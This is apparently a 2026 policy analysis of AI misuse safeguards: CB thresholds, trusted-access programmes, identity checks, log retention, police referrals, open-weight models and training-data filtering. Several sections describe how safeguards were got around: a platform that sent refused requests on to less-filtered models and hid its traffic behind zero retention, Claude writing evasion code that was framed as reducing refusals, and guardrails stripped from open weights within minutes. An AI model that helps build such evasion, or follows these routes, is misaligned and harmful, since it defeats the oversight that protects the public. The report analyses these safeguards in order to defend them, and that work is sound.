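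Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, as having crossed CB-1. It judges that the model has not crossed CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

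The strongest evidence for the higher threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. The graders estimated the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

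Anthropic takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 can cancel out a specialist's advantage. That may be right, but six teams is a very small sample. A random ranking would put at least two generalist pairs ahead of all the specialists 20% of the time. All six teams also used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

In a more realistic test, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, worked on catastrophic scenarios with an unfiltered version of the model. It helped them with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Testers found that its answers were too optimistic and contained errors that would have ruined a real project. It also sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan anyway. Experts rated its help in chemistry at or near the level of a specialist, higher than in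 biology, but it couldn't solve the problems of large-scale production.

Anthropic considers the risk of a catastrophe from a new kind of weapon low, but higher than with any previous model. The best models still seem weak at invention. OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to get dangerous new ideas from an unfiltered GPT-6.2 Astra, using simple, open-ended prompts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

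Anthropic's chemistry testers found that the model gave more help to people who already knew more, although most of the public argument has been about beginners. An expert can spot the errors that would ruin a beginner's project and already has the practical skills. In September Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research with Claude, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says the users in all five were scientists. Their questions are the hardest for a classifier to tell from legitimate work, and people like them are also the most likely to qualify for trusted access.

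## Controls on the account: identity checks, logs and reports to the police

Knowing who is asking gives a provider evidence that the wording of a request can't. For example, 1,000 people might ask for an exploit, one of them a criminal. If 90% of the honest people pass an identity check and the criminal has a 5% chance of passing, about 899 honest people and an average of 0.05 criminals get through. The chance that a user is a criminal is then about one in 18,000 among those approved, compared with one in 1,000 among everyone who asked.

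About 100 honest people fail the check or give up on it. A provider can reduce that number by asking for less, but that also makes it easier for criminals to pass.

Knowing who the user is also helps after the system has answered. The provider is more likely to recognise a banned person who returns under a new email address, and someone who has handed over a passport has more to lose by breaking the rules. If the provider has kept the account's earlier requests, it can also use them to judge a new one.

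### Applying for trusted access

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current terms:

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
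| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier includes Mythos, which Anthropic offered to only a few partners in June. By November, an independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport could apply to use Mythos 5.2, though with tighter safeguards than a professional attack team would face.

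Some requests stay off limits in every tier, including requests for help with destroying data on a large scale, knocking services offline, extortion, interfering with elections and anything the user openly says is malicious. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows.

An individual applicant has to show a physical photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

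Applicants for Red Team Access must show that they do red-team work. An established testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence, such as a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent redacted document from a client job. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation.

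Anthropic also asks how well organisations protect their accounts, because a thief who steals an approved customer's login also gets the customer's permissions. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key that expired after seven days would have given them a week at most, unless they could steal its replacement.

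An approved firm could also pass its access on to people nobody has checked, so by default approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs a second approval, and its clients usually receive finished reports without prompting the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts.

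Under an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic may turn down an organisation if its main business is not defence or if Anthropic cannot confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may be more likely to repurpose what the model produces.

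These checks establish who somebody is and what work they have done, but not whether they are honest. One of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Anthropic invites people who hunt for such rewards to apply for Defense Access and accepts their public profiles as evidence, so a criminal with that record might look like a good applicant.

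OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. As OpenAI described it in the spring of 2026, individuals verified their identity on a website, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative to approve a whole team. Researchers who needed a more capable or permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. All participants had to follow OpenAI's usage rules. The company hoped very few people would need to join, because it expected its classifiers to improve.

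Anthropic's cyber programme leaves its biology filters in place, so biologists need separate approval through the Life Sciences Verification Program. In August, when Fable 5's filter still blocked professional biology research, Anthropic said it was committed to opening its best biology capabilities to researchers through trusted access.

Vetting biologists is probably harder than vetting penetration testers. A tester can show written permission from the owner of a computer system, and Anthropic needs to know little beyond that. No similar document can show that a virus experiment is safe or that its sponsor wants only a vaccine, so a check on a biologist has to cover the institution and the project as well as the person.

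### Objections from applicants

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account by a software engineer who looked at Anthropic's requirements in November and went elsewhere. Claude had found a flaw in the engineer's own product, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Techtipsy objected to waiting several business days for permission to protect that product, to handing over a passport that might leak, to giving up any exemption from data storage, and to the chance of a refusal at the end of it all. The engineer turned instead to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running on European servers, which proved that the flaw was real, helped fix it and checked the fix.

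The objection to identity papers is harder to answer than the complaints about delays and data storage. In early October Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days, and it has since cut the target for the lowest tier to two days. People in the programme must accept data storage, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. Anthropic offers individuals no way to prove who they are except identity papers, and companies do lose such records. In one of the extortion cases, thieves took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from a technology provider.

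Techtipsy also points out that criminals don't apply for permission and can use an open-weight model whose refusals somebody has removed. This does limit what any identity check can do, but the check still keeps the newest capabilities from those criminals until open-weight models catch up. A few months may be enough for defenders to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

Freelance penetration testers have a separate complaint. Individuals can get only Defense Access, which covers checking a flaw but not developing exploits. A freelancer with 20 years of experience therefore can't get the access available to a small firm with two certified testers.

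A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't describe a way to appeal. If someone qualifies for a lower tier than the one they asked for, Anthropic grants the lower tier while it considers the rest of the request. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

People can appeal if Anthropic closes their account. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. The figures cover every kind of violation, including fake accounts created in bulk, so they don't give an error rate for bans over weapons. Anthropic closed about 63,000 accounts a day, far too many for staff to study each one carefully before acting.

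### Why providers keep logs

Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI, gave reporters an example of misuse that no single message reveals. According to Axios, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is ordinary, but together they could be preparation for breaking into the company's systems.

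Weak signs that a user is an attacker can add up over many messages. If an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary user to ask a certain question, the provider learns very little from seeing it once. But if an account asks 20 such questions and each is independent evidence, the odds that its owner is an attacker rise by a factor of 1.5^20, or about 3,300. A system that assesses each message with no record of earlier ones can only raise the odds by a factor of 1.5.

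Real questions aren't independent of each other, and a penetration tester might ask all 20 in an afternoon. A pattern of questions is therefore better evidence of the kind of work someone is doing than of their motive. The provider still has to know whether the person has permission to do that work, so logs and identity checks are more useful together.

Logs can also reveal an attack on the filter itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that keeps no record checks each request separately, and may block nearly all of them without anyone noticing that they belong to one attack.

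Anthropic's September report on misuse describes a person who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and used Claude to find suppliers, request price quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic says each request looked mundane. Only the larger record showed a plan to route European goods through China and Hong Kong to Russian buyers, which the person described in their own briefings as a way around trade controls.

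### The dispute over stored data

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for business customers, in force since June 9, 2026, applies to its most capable models on every platform that offers them, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it.

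Banks, hospitals and law firms often have duties of confidentiality that make even this difficult. In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic said the storage rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but called storage essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

Five days after that report appeared, OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns while the customer keeps the text and gets the full alert. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

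A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can check its own records and share some of them in an appeal. This protects privacy until there is a dispute, when a bank or law firm may have to either reveal confidential text to contest the decision or accept one it believes is wrong.

In September Anthropic moved towards the same design with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Customers can keep the logs under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of activity for problems such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that security departments now have to provide their own staff to handle the alerts.

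OpenAI now lists Private Safety Processing among the data controls for its API, and customers must set up the storage it uses. Anthropic planned to make its own system broadly available in the autumn. The terms of its Cyber Verification Program still describe general availability as being in the future, although they already cover the Mythos model it released in November.

In August Anthropic called storage essential, but a few weeks later, before the replacement was ready, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable. These customers are probably low-risk, since many are large regulated companies with their own security teams. But Anthropic could now find it harder to spot a stolen password at one of them, and stolen passwords were among its reasons for introducing the rule.

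### When the customer is the wrongdoer

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who sees a flag | If the customer is the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day storage | Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic can read flagged exchanges and close the account |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees type and severity | OpenAI can act on the signal but can't check it against the text |
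| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged text | OpenAI reviewers | OpenAI can read what its classifiers flag, after written notice |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer | The warning goes to the attacker's own organisation |

Warning a customer achieves nothing if the customer's managers are involved in the plan, though the classifiers that block individual requests still apply.

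OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, a measure it calls Safety Retention. It gives the customer written notice first, because zero retention would otherwise mean little to honest customers. But the notice also warns a customer who is misusing the model that OpenAI is about to start reading their data, so they can stop or move to another provider.

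OpenAI also has a middle option, in which it encrypts the stored text and bars human review unless the law requires it. A court could then obtain records that OpenAI's investigators are otherwise not allowed to open.

### Five cases from biology

The risk that a customer will use zero retention to conceal their activity is real. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described the research as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

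It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The operator sent their traffic through the United States to get around the regional block and used a service with zero data retention to hide its content. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model, a design meant to find whichever company's filter was weakest.

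Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies and with governments. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The operator had also added a test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

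This is the first of five biology cases in the September report, and the others are just as hard to judge:

| Research | What the classifiers did | What Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used older ones | Thousands of messages over several weeks; mostly clerical help with data and planning |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | Allowed it, because the project aimed to weaken the virus | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
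| Catalogue of animal venoms | Mostly allowed it, by design | The stated aim was painkillers, but the catalogue also covered paralysing substances |
| Redesigned toxins | Mostly allowed it, by design | The researcher told Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports |

Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals can help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, and research on venom has already led to medicines. A scientist might write a vague progress report to hide work on a weapon or to protect an unpublished discovery.

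The clearest violation in both toxin cases was using Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts for that reason, so it didn't have to decide whether the research was meant to cause harm. The regional rule makes enforcement easier, but it doesn't help against a similar researcher in a country where Claude is available.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This helps put the five cases in context, since Anthropic chose them because they were notable. Scientists at such institutions use Claude regularly, and a few of their projects could serve a weapons programme, but the search gives no estimate of how many do.

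The bird flu case is Anthropic's best evidence that its filters limit harm. The researcher had to use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology. But the case also shows that someone can exchange thousands of messages about a possible pandemic virus over several weeks with the models that have lighter safeguards. A provider that guards only its newest model may not notice for some time how people use its older ones.

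A provider can also monitor only its own service. In another case from the September report, a China-based researcher used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences and ran a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could see that the two were connected, but it had no control over what the researcher did with the second model.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier alone can't tell good uses of advanced biology from harmful ones, and that only people it has vetted should get the strongest capabilities. This conclusion also suits a company that wants customers to accept identity checks and data storage. Outsiders can't examine the accounts, so they have to largely trust Anthropic's interpretation. The evidence does support the narrower point that account details can suggest a problem the classifier misses. The grant application for the poxvirus project passed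 the classifier because nothing in it broke a rule. Only facts about the account, such as its random email address and its shared connections with banned users, suggested that anything was wrong.

### Eleven months without a filter

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had not been running for a large group of contractors paid to talk to its models and rate the answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a software setting meant only for internal use switched off the blocking on their traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access in that time, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

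The same setting switched off the logging of alarms, so no reviewer received a warning. Outside firms had hired and vetted the contractors. According to the risk report, many of these firms could not have stopped even a would-be attacker with basic technical training, and Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers, which left 62. This is reassuring, but an automated review, like a classifier, could miss messages that a careful attacker had written to look like ordinary science.

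Anthropic could do the review only because it still had the raw transcripts. If the same mistake had affected customers with zero retention, nobody could have found out 11 months later what they had asked. Storing text protects against the provider's own errors as well as clever users. Customers who hold their own logs would have to keep them for a long time to get the same benefit.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, mentions a smaller incident in which a few contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, and could talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Thezvi draws a sensible lesson from the larger gap. If someone claims to have got past the classifiers, there is a good chance that they found a route on which the classifiers weren't running, with no jailbreak involved. The published tests of classifiers,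 which measure how often attacks get through a working filter, can't reveal such a route.

### When a provider tells the police

US law requires providers to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, and Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. OpenAI keeps such images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention.

A provider has to use more judgement about when to report weapons cases. Anthropic says it shares what it learns with authorities "where appropriate". Police can also ask for a user's data, through a legal request or, if lives may be in danger, an emergency one. But they usually need to suspect somebody before they ask, and the provider may be the only one that suspects the user.

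In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company banned the account. The Wall Street Journal later reported that some employees had wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt people, which was its threshold for a referral. In February 2026, the person behind the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

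The Canadian government demanded an explanation, and OpenAI changed its policy within weeks. Its reviewers can now refer a user who seems dangerous even if the conversations don't mention a target, a method and a time. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also promised direct contact with the Canadian police and, because the attacker had opened a second account, better detection of banned users who return.

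The case for the looser rule is that police may know things a provider doesn't. Officers had already been to the attacker's home over concerns about mental health, and had once removed guns from it. They might have taken a report from OpenAI more seriously than OpenAI took the conversations. The ban closed the attacker's account, so OpenAI could no longer see what was written there.

The argument against a looser rule for reporting users to the police is that it would also affect novelists, frightened teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts, who write about violence too. Because attackers are rare, most people reported under such a rule will never have intended to hurt anyone. A visit from armed police does more harm than a refused answer, and people who fear one may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have steered them towards help. We can't tell from a single attack how many such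 reports would be worth making to prevent another.

A requirement that the danger be imminent fits biological weapons even less well than shootings. Someone trying to make a biological weapon could spend months learning laboratory skills without being close to an attack. By the time an attack was imminent, they might no longer need a chatbot, so the provider wouldn't see the threat. A sensible threshold would give more weight to the possible harm and the project's progress, and less to how soon an attack might happen.

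Local police are also the wrong people to call about a foreign scientist at a state laboratory. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic alerted government authorities and other AI companies, which could at least check their own systems for the same operator.

A provider's storage choices determine what it can give the police. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used a consumer account. OpenAI's new privacy system doesn't cover consumer accounts, so its staff could still read such conversations today. If a business customer with zero retention triggered the same warning, OpenAI would have no text to give the police. They would have to get it from the customer, who might be the suspect.

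## What remains of the safeguards in a downloaded model

A person who downloads a model gets the weights but none of the services the developer runs alongside them. The only safeguards left are those in the weights, which are trained refusals and gaps in what the model knows.

| Safeguard | After the download |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stays in the weights until somebody removes it |
| Knowledge left out of training | Stays missing until somebody supplies it |
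| Safety classifiers | Absent, unless the user installs one |
| Identity checks, logs and bans | Absent |
| Corrections and recall | The developer can publish a new version, but the old one keeps working |
| Licence terms | Still apply on paper, but are hard to enforce |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor a downloaded model, ban its users or withdraw it. On licences, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms explicitly forbade.

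Some developers publish classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, with their models, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch them on. A business can use them to guard against misuse by its users, but they don't protect the public from someone who runs the model on their own machine and leaves them off.

### Models with few refusals to lose

An open-weight model may have few or no refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, by the non-profit SaferAI. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. An ideal model would probably have helped with some of the biology tasks, but the complete lack of refusals suggests that Z.AI did very little to train the model to refuse such requests. Z.AI co-published the guidelines that describe safety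 training as the only safeguard that remains after a model is downloaded.

AISI's testers similarly found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past those refusals with little effort.

Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which further training with no harmful purpose eroded a model's safety training. A hospital that trains a model further on its own records might weaken its refusals without noticing, because standard tests often miss the change.

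### How common and how cheap removal is

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals by training the model further or editing the weights. This has become easier since 2023, when Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported that they had cut the refusal rate of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to about 1% for less than $200.

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, tried removing the guardrails from Meta and Google models. The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reports that a free tool removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, with no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. A stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code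 to steal credit card details and responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors.

The test shows that the refusals were gone, but the article reports no check on whether the answers were right or went beyond what a search engine would find. Some of this information is already published, since toxicology textbooks list lethal doses.

The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025 and had downloaded these models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that this kind of removal is a known technical challenge for all open models.

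Other counts show a similar trend. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models at the end of May 2026 that had been "abliterated", one method of removing guardrails, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR also cites research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on the site now outnumber those whose guardrails were removed by other methods.

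*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, had already identified more than 11,000 uncensored models in August 2025. That figure is higher because the study counted more kinds of model. It started from a small set of known examples and traced the models descended from them through further training, merging or compression. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that stripped models became rarer in between.

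These counts don't measure how many people use stripped models for harm. A popular model may appear on Hugging Face in a dozen compressed sizes, and one person can download several. The evidence about use is mostly anecdotal. NPR mentions people on X who said they had made pornography, a participant in a cybercrime forum who recommended the tool to someone planning scam calls, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. It also mentions lawful uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

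Removing a model's safeguards often makes it perform measurably worse. The outcome is harder to predict with very large models, although people have managed to remove them from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. A less accurate model that never refuses may be a poor guide to chemistry for a beginner.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, worries more about the models' tone. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to talk of building a bomb with bubbly encouragement, which could push an isolated person further. The two stripped models in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark complied with nearly every request, but the benchmark didn't measure whether they encouraged the user.

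### What the best open-weight models can do

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, the British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In the other, it had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into exploits.

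| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 (the best two) |
| Exploits that could take over the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the American models but stronger than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, which reached step 11 on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, similarly found that Kimi K3 was a more reliable attacker than GLM-5.2 but solved none of the problems in the firm's hardest set.

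The average understates the importance of the one complete attack. The institutes concluded from it that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and first gives it access. However, the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a similar attack on a real network could fail.

The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, to measure the models' full capabilities. When the public uses those models, the classifiers are on. Kimi K3's safeguards were on during testing, and they didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. An attacker choosing between the two would therefore compare Kimi K3's 17 steps with what a filtered American model would still complete, which is probably well under 28.5 steps.

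### Measuring the gap in months

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By December 3 no open-weight model had beaten that score, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

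The gap has usually been longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for a research group that tracks AI progress, compared GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, with earlier closed models.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
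| Barry, combined hacking score, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The lags depend on the test and the date, and the October figure predates Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. They also show only how far open-weight models trail the closed models that companies have released, and developers may have had stronger models in private for some time.

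AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports tests on new simulated networks with better defences. It says Kimi is the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, on three of these networks. The defences included real-time antivirus software and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. These results are too few to rank the models, but enough to put them in the same class. Neither model finished the hardest network. Kimi refused no tasks, so the testers didn't need a jailbreak.

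Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag is about five months and has hardly changed since the summer. In June only Anthropic's trusted partners could use Mythos 5, but by November anyone with enough hardware could download a model that does about as well on these tests, with no filter and no need to apply for access. The model is far too large for an ordinary home computer, but a well-funded criminal group could run it.

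AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. That works only if the fixes reach users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examines security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with this model doesn't have to find the flaw, because the fix shows where it is.

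Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of these, but an attacker could buy about 70 of its runs for the price of one with Claude.

Less is public about biology. Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, matches Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Anthropic thought Fable 5 risky enough in biology to block almost every biology question. The matching general score doesn't prove that Ergo knows as much virology, particularly if Amazon left some virology out of the training data. A comparison on biology alone would be much more useful.

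### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. If a developer instead removes dangerous material from the training data, the model never learns it, and a user cannot recover it by undoing the refusal training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents relevant to biological threats. The filter searched for suspicious terms and passed the documents that contained them to a classifier. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on other questions.

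The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the subject filtered out of their original training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Safeguards added after the main training failed after less than a tenth as much training.

A filtered model resists tampering for longer because an attacker has to supply each missing piece of knowledge. Teaching the model how one virus enters a cell doesn't teach it how to grow another. Refusal is easier to remove because it is close to a single habit that applies across many subjects. Weakening it on a few requests tends to weaken it on others, and all the knowledge behind it becomes available at once.

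The attacker also has to find suitable texts and filter out the rest. The 300 million tokens are roughly 225 million words, including any repeats. Someone who can assemble and check such a collection may already know much of what they wanted from the model.

But the computing is cheap. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

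A data-centre chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about nine hours for the job. Even with a generous allowance for waste, renting it would cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A larger model would cost more, but larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how this resistance changes with size. The test also relied on exam-style questions, which only roughly measure a model's ability to help someone with real laboratory work.

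### Where a search tool undoes the benefit

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if it appears in the prompt, which is a simpler way to lose the benefit of filtering. Many people now run local models with a search tool that automatically fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use a paper it doesn't remember, because the filter left its general skill at reading science intact.

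Adding a second kind of training, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful content, made this harder. The two defences covered different weaknesses, but no combination in the study, including this one, stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the documents.

Search restores only part of what filtering removes, because it finds only what is public, and a model with no background in a subject may not recognise a bad source. The user also has to know roughly what to look for. Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with the internet alone did far worse on biology problems than beginners with a model, so the ability to choose and combine facts matters. A filtered model with a search tool would probably help a beginner more than the internet alone but less than an unfiltered model. The size of the gain would depend on how much of that ability comes from the texts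 that were filtered out.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that models trained without dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using them for malicious purposes. This matters most while a model's refusals are still in place, because it has to recognise a pathogen to refuse to discuss it.

Filtering training data also restricts honest users more permanently than a refusal does. A vaccine researcher can apply for trusted access to a hosted model, but no credential will restore information that was left out of a downloaded model's training. Developers can lessen this problem by keeping an unfiltered version on their own servers.

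### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

OpenAI filtered the training data for its gpt-oss models in 2025, and Moonshot tried the same approach on a far larger model in 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company announced the cuts amid growing fears that autonomous AI could boost hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training, and traced this to security material in its general data and to security exercises later in training. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

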